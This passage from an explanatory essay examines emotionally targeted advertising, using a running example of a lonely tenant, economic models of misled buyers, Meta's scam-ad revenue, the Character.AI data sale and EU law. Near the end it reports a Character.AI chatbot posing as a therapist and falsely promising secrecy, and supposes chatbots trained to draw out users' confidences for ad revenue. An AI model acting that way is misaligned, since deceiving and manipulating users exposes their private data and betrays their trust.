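Noggle's definition is harder to apply to Ruth's case. Unlike Jill's worry, Ruth's fear is relevant, because she owes rent and the loan would pay it. The lender must be doing something else wrong, such as making the speed of the loan seem more important than the $75 fee, or tempting her to borrow when it knows she would be wiser to ask her landlord for a few more days first. Under his definition, a lender that had convinced itself the loan was her best option wouldn't be manipulating her, however bad the terms. Noggle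 adds that sincere conduct can be wrong for other reasons, but his definition still gives companies an incentive not to examine their sales methods too closely.

All three definitions require intention, which makes them hard to apply when software finds the method. A system trained on sales could learn to show loans to people who type quickly at midnight, even if nobody at the company knew these people were panicking. Once managers discover the pattern and leave the system running, it is reasonable to say they intend the result. Until then, they may be careless rather than manipulative, though Ruth would pay the same $75 in either case.

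Mistakes by the software matter less, because Noggle defines manipulation as an attempt. A lender that tried to exploit a user's panic would be acting manipulatively even if the user turned out to be writing a short story. The weak evidence that software can read moods is a reason to expect fewer attempts to succeed, but it doesn't excuse making them.

### If all advertising appeals to feeling

A defender of the industry can reply that advertising has always sold perfume with romance and insurance with fear. If every emotional appeal were manipulative, nearly all advertising would be manipulation. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith accepted something close to that conclusion in 1958, when he called advertising "the manipulation of consumer desire". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes two replies to such critics: Robert Arrington's 1982 argument that advertising very seldom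 manipulates people, and Michael Phillips's 1997 argument that some of it does but that critics vastly overestimate its power.

Sunstein accepts much of this defence. Everyone knows that a car company wants to sell cars, and convention allows it to show a glamorous couple getting out of one. He admits that such an advertisement may not engage people's judgement enough, but some people enjoy mild forms of manipulation, and he thinks that trying to eliminate them all would be "a bit inhuman".

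Tailoring weakens this defence because the convention depends on people knowing what they are looking at. Ruth can discount the glamorous couple on a billboard because she knows the company shows them to everyone. She can't make the same allowance for a loan offer if she doesn't know her panic triggered it. A friend or a journalist can also criticise the billboard, but Ruth may be the only person who sees her version of the loan offer.

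A platform could also try to create the mood. Sunstein's *Manipulation* describes a 2012 experiment in which Facebook altered the feeds of 689,003 users for a week. People who saw fewer positive posts then wrote fewer positive posts. The effects were tiny, and Facebook wasn't trying to sell those users anything. By Sunstein's definition, changing someone's mood is manipulation only if the aim is to influence a choice. A platform that made people gloomier so that they would buy comforting products would meet that condition.

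Telling people about the tailoring may not be enough. Suppose the lender's advertisement said "You are seeing this because you seem frightened about money." The influence would no longer be hidden, so it wouldn't be manipulation in the strict sense Susser and colleagues use. Sunstein argues that a person's consent can justify manipulation but that transparency can't. He seems right about this case, because a frightened person may read the notice, believe it, and still be too frightened to compare loans. The e-book experiment, in which labels and a warning made little clear difference, also suggests that disclosure may not restore careful judgement.

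Tailoring can also make an emotional appeal more appropriate. A citywide advertisement urging people to worry about debt will upset many who have none, while a tailored one could offer free debt advice only to people who need it. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) suggest in *Online Manipulation* that people may tolerate more outside influence on what they buy than on how they vote. That seems reasonable for a purchase like boots, but a large loan can affect someone's life more than most elections do.

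### Measuring what the buyer loses

*Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) separates two objections to manipulation. The first is that it insults people's dignity and takes away their agency, which could be true even if they gained from it. The second is that it is likely to leave people worse off, because they usually know more about their own lives than the outsider whose choice replaces theirs. The second objection has exceptions, and Sunstein points out that someone manipulated into buying a car might end up enjoying it very much.

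To measure the loss, suppose a product costs $3 to make and sells for $8. One person learns of it from an advertisement, buys it, and values it at $10. Another buys it because the same advertisement makes it feel worth $10, but will value it at only $6.

| | Informed buyer | Misled buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Value the buyer expects | $10 | $10 |
| Value the buyer gets | $10 | $6 |
| Buyer's gain or loss | +$2 | −$2 |
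| Seller's profit | $5 | $5 |
| Combined gain | $7 | $3 |

The seller earns $5 from each buyer, so its profit is the same whether the advertisement is useful or misleading. The combined gain to buyer and seller is positive even when the buyer is misled, because that person values the product at more than it costs to make. An economist who added up everyone's gains would count the sale as an improvement, although the buyer would have been better off without it. The combined gain would become a loss only if the misled buyer valued the product at less than the $3 it costs to make.

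If an advertisement brings in many such customers and a share q of them are misled, the average customer gains

2(1 − q) − 2q = 2 − 4q

If a quarter of customers are misled, customers gain $1 each on average. If half are misled, the average gain is zero, and if three-quarters are, customers lose $1 each on average. The seller makes $5 per sale in all three cases, and a perfect randomised test of how many purchases the advertisement caused would give the same result in each.

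Researchers would have to find out what people thought of the product after the mood had passed and they knew why they had seen the advertisement. Returns and repeat purchases provide some evidence. Asking people immediately is less useful. Most of the e-book shoppers who had kept their choice still kept it after hearing the experiment explained, but they hadn't read the books yet.

Even someone who judges a product's value correctly may be worse off because the product exists. In the American Academy of Sciences and Letters interview, Sunstein describes research on "product traps". University students wanted perhaps $50 or $100 to give up social media for a month on their own, but many would have paid to give it up if everyone in their group did the same. They used it partly to avoid being left out. If an advertisement told Ruth that everyone on the Saturday walk wore its brand of boots,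 the boots could become worth buying, but she could also wish that nobody had them.

### How long a false appeal lasts

A misled buyer may eventually discover the mistake, and a seller that wants repeat business has to consider when that will happen. *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2024) presents a mathematical model of this problem. In the model, each product is either good or bad, and some bad products are "glossy", meaning their faults stay hidden for a while. Its examples include mobile games that attract people with sophisticated graphics and easy early wins. In *How AI Could Potentially Manipulate Consumers*, from Duke's Fuqua School of Business, Makhdoumi also mentions the forces behind impulse buying.

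The model works as follows:

- A platform offers a user one product at a time, and can sell the same product to that user again and again.
- Someone who buys a bad product eventually gets bad news about it, but not while the gloss lasts. Good products never produce bad news and are never glossy.
- The platform charges as much as the user thinks the product is worth.
- Before AI, the platform knows no more than the user. With AI, it learns from the behaviour of similar people which products are glossy at the start.
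- The user doesn't realise that the platform knows this, and so learns nothing from its choice of what to offer.

Suppose a good product is worth $100 and a bad one is worth nothing. Half of all products are good, and half of the bad ones start out glossy. A buyer who can't tell good products from bad will pay $50. Without AI, buyers break even on average, because $50 is the average value of a product.

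Of every four products, two are good and two are bad. Only one of the four is glossy, and it is bad. Two of the three products without gloss are good, so a product without gloss is worth $67 on average. A user who pays $50 for one gains $17 on average. A glossy product is worth nothing, so a user who pays $50 for it loses all $50.

The platform gets $50 from the first sale either way, so its choice depends on later sales. A product without gloss has a one-in-three chance of being bad, in which case bad news will end the sales. The glossy product is certainly bad, but no bad news can arrive until the gloss wears off. Until then, the user becomes more confident with every purchase. If μ is the user's estimate of the chance that the product is good, it grows at the rate

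dμ/dt = γμ(1 − μ)(1 − λ)

Here γ is how quickly bad news reaches people who buy a bad product without gloss, and λ is the user's estimate of the chance that a bad product still has gloss. The price rises with μ. If the gloss never wore off, the user would eventually pay nearly $67 each time for something worthless.

The main result depends on ρ, the rate at which gloss wears off. Gloss lasts 1/ρ on average, so at a rate of 0.1 per month it lasts ten months. If gloss wears off quickly enough, the platform does better by steering people away from glossy products, and both the platform and its users gain from AI. If gloss lasts long enough, the platform earns more by selling glossy products. Its profit then rises, but users lose and their combined gain falls.

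A larger selection can make users worse off. In the example, one product in four is glossy, so the chance that a platform has at least one glossy product is 44% with two products and 94% with ten. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that when gloss is long-lived, adding products harms users if there are already enough products and users start with similar beliefs about all of them.

These results come from a mathematical model, so they don't show how long gloss lasts on any real product, and they provide little information about gloss that lasts a moderate time. The model also has only one platform, so users can't leave for a more honest competitor.

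The most important assumption is that users never realize what the platform knows. Acemoglu and colleagues note that if users did, they could treat any unexpected offer as a sign of manipulation, and the platform might be unable to use its knowledge at all. They leave open whether manipulation would last once people got used to these systems.

The model fits a subscription or a game better than a single emotional purchase. In the model, short-lived gloss is harmless because the platform wants to keep selling to the same user. Ruth's panic about the rent may be just as brief, lasting an hour, but a lender that needs her to sign only once has no such reason to hold back. For a one-off purchase, it matters more whether the feeling lasts longer than the time she has to cancel.

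### If the advertisement made the product worth more

One answer to the $10 and $6 example is that the advertisement may have changed the second buyer's taste, so that the product really became worth $10 to them and they weren't misled. The buyer lost $2 by the old taste but gained $2 by the new one, and it isn't obvious why the old taste should count for more.

Becker and Murphy go further and deny that the taste changed, since they treat the advertisement as a complement to the product. In Chicago Booth's account, they ask why anyone says advertisements shift tastes when nobody says so about horror films, expensive cars or opera tickets. They also cite a study in which people paid more attention to advertisements for a car after buying it. On their theory, owning the car made its advertisements more enjoyable.

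This could be true of some products. Suppose the $8 product lasts ten months. Without the advertisement it would give its owner $0.60 of value a month, or $6 in total. The feeling that the advertisement created adds $0.40 a month for as long as it lasts. If it lasts m months, the product is worth

6 + 0.4m

The buyer breaks even when the feeling lasts five months, gains $2 when it lasts all ten, and loses $2 when it disappears before the parcel arrives. Expensive running shoes may make someone feel like an athlete for a long time, while a purchase that seems comforting at midnight may be much less so by morning.

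The theory doesn't fit the loan well. A frightening advertisement doesn't make $500 worth any more to Ruth, and two weeks later she still has to repay $575. Sunstein cites brain research suggesting that some people think of their future selves almost as strangers. An advertiser could persuade such people to take something now and leave the "stranger" to pay for it.

An advertisement can also work by making competing products seem worse, as Quiggin points out, or by making people discontented with what they own. Suppose Ruth gets $5 of value from her old boots and would get $10 from a new pair that costs $8. She keeps the old ones, because the new pair would leave her with $2 of value after paying for it. If an advertisement then makes the old boots feel worth only $1, she buys the new pair and ends up with $2 of value instead of the $5 she had before she saw the advertisement. Becker and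 Murphy's theory allows for such cases.

Becker and Murphy's assumption that tastes are stable is also more a method than a finding. Stigler and Becker wrote in *De Gustibus* that the only persuasive way to support it was to show how much behaviour it could explain. Becker and Murphy's theory could accurately predict that Ruth will buy the boots without showing whether she is better off.

Their test asks whether people would pay to see an advertisement or to avoid it. This is hard to apply to tailored advertising, because Ruth can't know which of her feelings an advertisement will play on until she has seen it. A subscription that removes all advertisements shows at most what she would pay to avoid all of them together. She might happily keep the news about Saturday walks but pay a great deal never to see the midnight loan advertisement.

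## Documented harms to vulnerable people, fraud victims and privacy

Fraud is the best-documented harm of online advertising. Criminals have used advertisements on Facebook and Instagram to take large sums from people. Companies have collected and passed on intimate information, but there is little evidence of how this has harmed anyone. The claim that a platform sold advertisers access to people when they were vulnerable rests mainly on a leaked document and a former executive's testimony. None of these cases includes a measurement of the harm caused by tailoring an advertisement to someone's emotions.

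### Teenagers' moods

In May 2017 the newspaper *The Australian* reported on a confidential document by two Facebook executives in Australia. SFist (2017) describes it as part of a pitch to a major Australian bank about reaching users as young as 14 at "moments when young people need a confidence boost". According to IAPP's *Leak reveals Facebook ad campaign targeting teens' emotional states*, the 23-page document listed moods that Facebook could pinpoint, including feeling stressed, insecure, useless and "a failure". It also covered detecting when young users were interested in body confidence or losing weight.

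Facebook called the newspaper's story misleading. In *Comments on Research and Ad Targeting*, the company said that it offered no tools for targeting people by emotional state. It said that an Australian researcher had done the analysis with anonymous data about groups, to help marketers understand how people express themselves. Facebook said nobody had used the work to target advertisements, but admitted that the research had not gone through its usual review.

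The critics' concerns could be valid even if Facebook's statement about its tools was true. If the bank learned only that teenagers tend to feel anxious on Sunday evenings, it could buy advertisements for that time without knowing which teenagers were anxious, though it would also reach many who weren't. The Center for Digital Democracy, a campaign group, joined others in asking Facebook to publish the document and explain its practices.

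Sarah Wynn-Williams, who worked at Facebook from 2011 to 2017, told a Senate hearing in April 2025 that the company could identify when 13- to 17-year-olds felt worthless or helpless and shared this with advertisers. If a girl deleted a selfie, she said, advertisers could treat it as a good time to sell her a beauty product. Wynn-Williams had recently published a memoir, *Careless People*. Senator Marsha Blackburn said at the hearing that the book calls Facebook's denial a lie and accuses the company of refusing to audit the practice, according to a transcript by Tech Policy Press.

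Facebook has acknowledged studying people's emotional expression for marketers. The claim that it told advertisers about individual teenagers' moods is still an allegation, though Wynn-Williams, who made it, worked there at the time. She named no advertiser in that exchange, and neither she nor the reports of the leak gave data on what teenagers bought or how they felt afterwards. The leaked document is also weak evidence of what Facebook could do, because sales pitches often exaggerate and software still reads moods unreliably.

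The evidence on advertisements for gambling, loans and diet products is similarly thin. People at risk may well respond more to these advertisements, but it is unclear how much more harm they suffer when a company tailors the message to their mood. A platform could find out by withholding tailored advertisements from a random group and comparing its gambling losses, missed repayments or symptoms of eating disorders with those of other users.

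Results for people at risk would need to be reported separately. If tailoring made 1% of a betting company's customers lose an extra $600 a month and had no effect on the others, the average loss would rise by $6 a month. A company could call that negligible even if some customers could no longer pay their rent.

### Fraudulent advertising at Meta

The evidence on fraud is much stronger. Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham won a Pulitzer Prize for reporting on Meta that drew on its internal documents. The first article appeared in November 2025. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints the articles.

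In late 2024, Meta projected that advertisements for scams, illegal casinos and banned goods, including medical products, would bring in about $16 billion that year, or 10.1% of its revenue. Meta's staff put annual income from advertisements with clear signs of fraud at about $7 billion, or roughly 4.4% of revenue. They estimated that Meta showed such advertisements 15 billion times a day, about four times for each daily user. By these estimates, Meta earned about an eighth of a cent each time it showed one.

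Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, called the 10.1% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive". He said Meta had later found that the true figure was lower, because the estimate included many legitimate advertisements, but he declined to give it. He also said users' reports of scam advertisements had fallen 58% in 18 months. That is encouraging, but people don't report scams they haven't noticed, and some may give up reporting. In 2023, Meta's safety staff estimated that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid reports about scam messages.

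Meta's income doesn't measure victims' losses, but some of these are well documented. In March 2025, American prosecutors said the FBI had seized $214 million in proceeds from a stock scam that used Facebook and Instagram ads. People who clicked ended up in WhatsApp groups, where fraudsters posing as American investment advisers persuaded them to buy shares at vastly inflated prices.

A British regulator found that Meta's products played a part in 54% of losses from payment scams in 2023. That figure covers all scams on Meta's products, many of which involve no advertising. Mike Lavery, a former Canadian army officer, lost C$40,000 to someone using a former colleague's hijacked Facebook account. He said his guard was down because he thought he was talking to a trusted friend. Such scams may be the closest thing to emotional tailoring in these reports, but they don't show what tailored advertisements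 do.

### How an auction can find the most susceptible people

An advertising system can find people who are easy to defraud even if no one chooses to target them. In the auction described earlier, an advertisement's score depends on the bid multiplied by the predicted chance of a response. The figures below are invented and leave out the quality term. Suppose a fake debt-relief company bids $1 for a click, and the best rival advertisement scores $0.020 for every user.

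| Viewer | Chance of clicking on the scam | Scam's score | Score after a penalty that halves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desperate about money | 5% | $0.050, wins | $0.025, wins |
| Somewhat worried about money | 3% | $0.030, wins | $0.015, loses |
| Everyone else | 0.1% | $0.001, loses | $0.0005, loses |

Without a penalty, the scam reaches only people who are worried or desperate. The software learns that people who behave in certain ways, such as reading about debt late at night, click more often, so the scammer doesn't have to ask for desperate people and Meta doesn't have to label them. The same process helps an honest boot shop find hikers, but with a fraud, the people most likely to respond are also the most likely to lose money.

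The penalty in the last column represents a real policy. According to the Reuters reports, Meta bans an advertiser only when its software estimates at least a 95% chance of fraud. It lets suspected advertisers below that threshold continue but charges them more to win auctions. Suppose the software estimates a 90% chance of fraud for each of 100 advertisers. If the estimates are right, banning them all would stop 90 frauds and hurt 10 honest businesses. Meta's policy lets all 100 keep advertising at a higher price.

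In the example, the penalty keeps the scam from people who are only somewhat worried, but desperate people still see it. Stone said tests after Meta introduced these penalties found fewer scam reports and slightly lower advertising revenue, which suggests the policy reduced fraud overall. Those results don't show whether the remaining victims were more vulnerable than before.

Meta's documents provide some direct evidence of the sorting process. They note that people who click on scam advertisements are likely to see more of them, because the system treats a click as a sign of interest. This could concentrate fraud on people who have already fallen for it once. But the evidence doesn't show that the system detects fear or loneliness, and someone who clicked out of curiosity could also be shown more scams.

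AI can also improve fraudulent advertisements. To test Meta's controls, Horwitz placed advertisements offering a return of 10% a week, which would multiply an investment about 142 times in a year. They reached more than 20,000 people and drew dozens of inquiries. Meta's systems also offered to improve the advertisements with AI. In October 2026, Rhode Island sued Meta, alleging among other things that its AI tools sometimes helped scammers. *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes one advertisement in the case that promised to reverse Alzheimer's disease in 45 days and ran in more than 2,000 versions. So many versions could help a platform find the best appeal for each viewer, but scammers may also vary an advertisement to avoid detection.

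### Meta's response and the lawsuits

The documents suggest that Meta could have stopped more fraud but worried about the cost. In the first half of 2025, Meta did not allow the team that vetted suspicious advertisers to take actions costing more than 0.15% of revenue, or about $135 million. Meta was earning $3.5 billion every six months from the scam advertisements with the highest legal risk, so the team could have removed less than 4% of that income before reaching the limit. Stone said the 0.15% figure came from a revenue projection and wasn't a hard limit.

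In 2024, about 19% of Meta's advertising revenue from China came from scams, illegal gambling and other banned content. A special team cut this to 9% in the second half of the year. Meta then disbanded the team and dropped some other measures, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%. The timing suggests that enforcement made a large difference, though other things may also have changed. Stone said that the team was always meant to be temporary and that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide.

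Meta's *Leading Tech Companies Join Global Law Enforcement in Major Crackdown* (2026) describes the company's work with 14 other technology companies and police from ten countries to disrupt scam networks in West Africa. Meta had also planned to cut the share of its revenue from scams and banned goods to 7.3% by the end of 2025 and 6% by the end of 2026. Even if Meta met the second target, that share would be nearly $4 billion a quarter at its late-2026 revenue level.

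The courts have not settled how much responsibility Meta bears. In June 2026 a federal judge in California dismissed a case claiming that Meta's AI tools had enabled investment scams, according to Law360's *Meta Beats Investors' Suit Over AI-Powered Facebook Scams*. He ruled that federal securities law barred the claims, so the decision doesn't show whether the tools helped the scammers. MediaPost's *Meta Sued Over Crypto Scams* (2026) reports a separate case by three users who say they lost money. Meta argues that its terms of service don't promise "the impossible task" of keeping all misleading content from users, according to MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026).

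On 3 December, the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that Meta had failed to protect users from scam advertisements, which had appeared billions of times in the European Union. Meta can respond before any final decision (Smalley, *European Commission*, 2026). It "firmly" rejects the finding, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU Says Meta Failed to Stop Scam Ads on Facebook, Instagram* (2026).

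### Using conversations to choose advertisements

Meta's use of AI conversations for advertising is documented, but any harm from it has not been measured. When Meta announced the practice, more than a billion people a month were using its AI. The policy covers both spoken and typed conversations. Conversations on WhatsApp can affect advertisements on other Meta apps only if a person has linked the accounts. The announcement mentions tools for adjusting which advertisements people see, but no setting that fully prevents their AI conversations from being used for advertising.

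Open Terms Archive's *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* reports that, under its revised policy, Facebook collects what people say to its AI, the AI's replies, any actions people ask it to take, and their feedback on it.

Meta says it doesn't use conversations about health to show people advertisements, but conversations about other subjects may still reveal facts about their health. Suppose Ruth is pregnant and has told nobody. She asks a chatbot for ginger recipes, hiking trousers with a looser waist, and walks with plenty of toilets. None of these requests is obviously about health, but software trained on clicks could learn that people who make all three often click on advertisements for prams. Kosinski and colleagues' model inferred people's politics from their Likes in much the same way.

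If the software correctly identifies Ruth as pregnant, a pram advertisement could reveal her secret to anyone who looks at her phone. If it is wrong, the advertisement could start a false rumour or upset someone who has been trying to have a child. A more accurate system would make fewer of these mistakes but reveal more pregnancies that people want to keep private.

A wrong guess can also affect what people see. If software wrongly judges that someone is short of money, they might see expensive loans instead of ordinary bank accounts. Ruth could correct a false statement in her own profile, but she can't easily correct an inference she has never seen. These harms are plausible, but it is hard to say how common they are because the people affected may never connect what happened to them with an advertising system.

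The evidence that Meta has misled people about privacy is stronger. A New Mexico jury found that the company had wilfully lied 26 times about subjects including data privacy, hate speech and misinformation, according to Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds*. Some of the lies concerned Meta's investigation of app developers after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained data on millions of Facebook users. A judge later ordered Meta to pay $25 billion, according to Law360's *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial*. The verdict wasn't about emotional advertising, but it is a good reason to want independent checks on Meta's promises about AI conversations.

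### The sale of Character.AI

Private conversations may pass to a new owner, even if the company that held them used them carefully. Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters such as friends and therapists, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and put its business up for sale. The Justice Department's bankruptcy official and a coalition of states asked the court to appoint a privacy ombudsman. The company replied that its privacy policy already allowed it to transfer the data, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). The judge didn't require an ombudsman but encouraged the company to consider one.

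Constantin (2026) reports in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* that 42 attorneys general opposed the planned auction of Character.AI user data. The auction covered more than 21 million American accounts, including over 2.1 million belonging to minors. Some users had discussed self-harm, eating disorders or suicidal thoughts with chatbots that played therapists and doctors. The records also included IP addresses, which can help identify people, and risk scores that Character.AI had given to users it flagged. A novelist who asked a chatbot about suicide for a book could have such a score and never know that a new owner had it.

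The states pointed out that Character.AI had told users in its privacy policy that it did not sell personal information for money. They also said the proposed deal did not limit what the buyer could do with the data. Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* that promises about users' privacy would end when the original $10 million sale closed.

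The company disputes that this is a sale of data. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), it says the winning bidder, Smirks and Pangs, will keep the service running and needs the records so people can continue their conversations. The buyer will not receive under-18s' accounts or data, which meets one of the states' main concerns. The company also says the buyer is committed to high privacy standards, but this is weaker protection than a limit in the contract. The court is due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December.

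The winning bid was just over $32 million, or about $1.70 for each adult American account. The bid also covered the brand, the apps and the AI models, so the buyer may have paid very little for the conversations themselves. But the price reflects what the buyer expects to earn, and a user could lose far more than $1.70 if, for example, their messages about an eating disorder reached an employer.

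So far, the dispute has shown that a company can treat intimate conversations as part of a business it sells, but not that anyone will use them for advertising or that any user has suffered a loss. Theft could be more dangerous, because a criminal who stole the records would have no service to run and no reason to exclude children.

### Trust and the incentive to draw out confidences

People can't easily judge these risks while talking to a chatbot. *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) describes a test by two consumer groups in which a Character.AI chatbot posed as a therapist and promised that anything the user shared would stay "just between you and me". The chatbot could not keep that promise, but a lonely or frightened person might well have believed it.

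If advertisers pay more for detailed information about people, a chatbot company has a reason to encourage this kind of openness. The experiment by Peters and colleagues, in which a chatbot secretly assessed people's personalities, suggests that such encouragement would work. A company could also build a chatbot that does this by accident, if it trained the chatbot to increase advertising revenue and personal questions turned out to help. No public evidence shows that Meta or OpenAI has trained its chatbot this way. OpenAI's ban on advertisements near sensitive subjects reduces the incentive to do so, but a company would still benefit from learning about its users' tastes and plans.

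Meta's experience suggests that a company can sometimes keep its users after losing their trust, though companies often argue that they can't do without it. *Low-quality content never dented Meta's ad numbers, Horwitz tells BBC* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, according to an internal memo, users distrusted the company but kept logging in. But people may stay on Facebook because their friends are there, and switching to another chatbot is easier, so trust may matter more to OpenAI than it has to Meta.

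A loss of trust could also harm people who never buy anything, especially those with the most to hide, by discouraging them from asking chatbots for help. A tenant who couldn't pay her rent might learn about free debt advice from a chatbot, but she might not ask if she expected to see loan advertisements for months afterwards.

OpenAI's measures of consumer trust may not show whether people have stopped asking certain questions. The company introduced advertisements in different countries at different times, so it could check whether people asked fewer questions about debt or illness after the advertisements began, compared with people in countries that didn't have them yet.

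## What the law forbids and how much profit it would remove

Neither European Union law nor American federal law has a general ban on showing an adult an advertisement because software has inferred that she is lonely. Several laws could apply if the company also misleads her, uses her health data or seriously harms her. In November 2026 the European Commission proposed a law that would tighten some of these rules, but most advertising of this kind would remain legal.

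Suppose software infers from Ruth's late-night messages that she is lonely, and the boot shop pays to show her this ad at that moment: "New in town? Our Saturday walks start at the shop door". The walks exist, the boots are good, and the price is the usual $150. On another night, a lender uses the same inference to offer her the $500 loan described earlier, with its $75 fee. Most of the laws treat these two ads differently because the legal test is harm or deception, not loneliness.

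### Sensitive data and consent in Europe

The EU's Digital Services Act has two rules on profiling for advertisements. Article 28(2) forbids online platforms to use profiling to choose advertisements for people they know with reasonable certainty to be minors. Ruth is 41, so only Article 26(3) could help her. It forbids platforms to choose advertisements using profiling based on "special categories" of data, such as health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation, even if the user consents.

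Loneliness is not on the list, but health is, including mental health, so a platform could not use an inference that Ruth is depressed. European courts have also widened the categories to cover data from which someone could infer a sensitive fact with sufficient likelihood, according to CIPL (2026), a privacy think tank that considers new rules on vulnerability unnecessary. Ruth's three messages about knowing nobody in the city describe her social life, but if she also mentions that she can't sleep and has stopped eating, the inference that she is lonely starts to look like one about her health.

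A company could try to comply with this rule by recording that Ruth is "new in town" instead of lonely. The advertisement would still reach nearly the same people on the same nights. It is also unclear how far Article 26(3) covers chatbots, because the Act defines an online platform as a service that spreads its users' information to the public, and a private conversation doesn't do that.

Data-protection law applies to chatbots and shops as well as platforms. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company needs a legal basis for using any personal data. In 2023 the EU's highest court held that Meta could not rely on its own business interests to personalise advertising without users' consent. Consent must be freely given, specific and informed. If Ruth once agreed to "personalised ads", it is hard to argue that she knowingly agreed to ads timed for when she felt loneliest.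 But a company could show her such ads if it asked her plainly and she agreed.

These rules may become looser. In November 2025, the Commission proposed a package to amend the GDPR, the cookie rules and other digital laws, with promised savings for business of €5 billion by 2029 (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*).

### Manipulation and serious harm

The EU's AI Act comes closer to the subject. Two of the bans in its Article 5, which have applied since February 2025, concern influence on people's decisions:

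- Article 5(1)(a) covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour.
- Article 5(1)(b) covers AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation".

Both bans apply only if the system causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Selling Ruth a pair of good boots at the usual price doesn't cause such harm, even if she regrets buying them. The Act's preamble also states that common and legitimate advertising practices that comply with other laws do not in themselves count as harmful manipulation.

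In guidelines published in February 2025, the Commission said that loneliness is not a "specific social or economic situation", because anyone can experience it. It left open whether exploiting loneliness could breach the ban on manipulative techniques. Debt can count as an economic situation, so the lender faces more legal risk than the shop. A regulator would still have to show that a $75 fee, perhaps repeated as Ruth renews the loan, amounts to significant harm.

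The Act also has rules on emotion recognition, but they cover only systems that use biometric data such as faces and voices, so they generally don't apply to software that reads Ruth's typed messages. For most companies, the fine for breaking Article 5 can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Privacy Laws & Business' *EU proposal on Digital Fairness Act expected by the end of 2026* reports that the European Parliament and Council provisionally agreed on amendments to the Act in May 2026. The Commission's original plan for those amendments would mainly have delayed the rules on high-risk systems, and it left these two bans unchanged.

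The 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive may fit Ruth's case best. In deciding whether a sales practice is aggressive, authorities consider whether the trader knowingly exploited a misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair the customer's judgement. The Commission's 2021 guidance on the directive gives a similar example, in which a trader learns that a teenager is in a vulnerable mood and uses this to time an emotional advertisement.

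So the argument by FEDMA, the marketing federation, that existing law can already deal with exploitation has some merit, but a general rule can be hard to enforce. The directive already made many "dark patterns" (designs that trick or pressure people, such as fake countdowns) illegal. Yet a 2022 study for the Commission found at least one on 97% of the most popular websites and apps, according to BEUC's *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers*. Emotional targeting may be even harder to police, because an inspector can see a dark pattern on the screen but can't see why Ruth was shown a boot advertisement at midnight.

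### The Digital Fairness Act

According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025), the Commission's 2024 review of consumer law identified as a problem advertising that exploits personal problems, financial challenges or "negative mental states". On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act*, which would replace the 2005 directive. Its explanatory memorandum (European Commission, 2026) says the proposal stems from a mandate that covered online profiling, "especially where consumer vulnerabilities are exploited for commercial purposes". Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions, and the rules would apply 12 months after the law entered into force.

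Much of the proposal concerns games, subscriptions, influencers and services that keep people scrolling. *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), from the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, goes through the articles, four of which matter for Ruth.

**Article 10** would forbid traders from designing or running online interfaces in a way "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or otherwise distort their economic behaviour. It would cover every trader with an online interface, whereas similar wording in the Digital Services Act applies only to platforms and has large exceptions. If the lender's page showed Ruth a false ten-minute deadline, Article 10 would clearly apply. It is less clear whether choosing when to show an honest advertisement counts as designing or running an interface.

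Article 12, on personalised advertising, would extend two Digital Services Act bans to traders that aren't platforms: the ban on profiling minors and the ban on using special categories of data. This could close the gap for chatbots. It adds no ban on using loneliness, debt or grief, so the shop's advertisement would be lawful under Article 12 as long as the software had not used health data or other sensitive information.

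**Article 13** would forbid personalised prices that are reasonably likely to cause harm, when the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the customer is a minor or vulnerable. The contrast with Article 12 is odd because, if Ruth's state counted as vulnerability, a seller could break the law by charging her more because of it, but not by choosing that moment to sell to her at the normal price.

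Under **Article 5(3)**, authorities usually judge whether a practice is unfair by its effect on an average consumer. If the practice affects vulnerable people in particular, they judge it by its effect on someone in that group. The directive defined vulnerable people by infirmity, age or credulity. The proposal replaces infirmity with disability and adds "any specific misfortune or circumstance" grave enough to impair the consumer's judgement.

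Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome this as recognition that personal circumstances, and not just belonging to a category, can make someone vulnerable. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), an adviser at EDRi, is much less satisfied in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*. Under the heading "Apparently, being vulnerable is no longer enough", she argues that exhaustion, financial pressure, emotional distress or loneliness can change how anyone responds to a seller.

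Both readings are fair, because the wording covers temporary circumstances, but only serious ones. A recent bereavement would probably qualify. One lonely evening in a new city probably wouldn't, although it may be enough for an advertiser's purposes. Even if Ruth qualified, Article 5(3) wouldn't by itself make the advertisement illegal, because an authority would still have to show that the advertisement was unfair from her point of view.

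### The ban that Article 12 leaves out

According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the preferred option in the Commission's impact assessment included a wider ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities. Article 12 contains no such ban.

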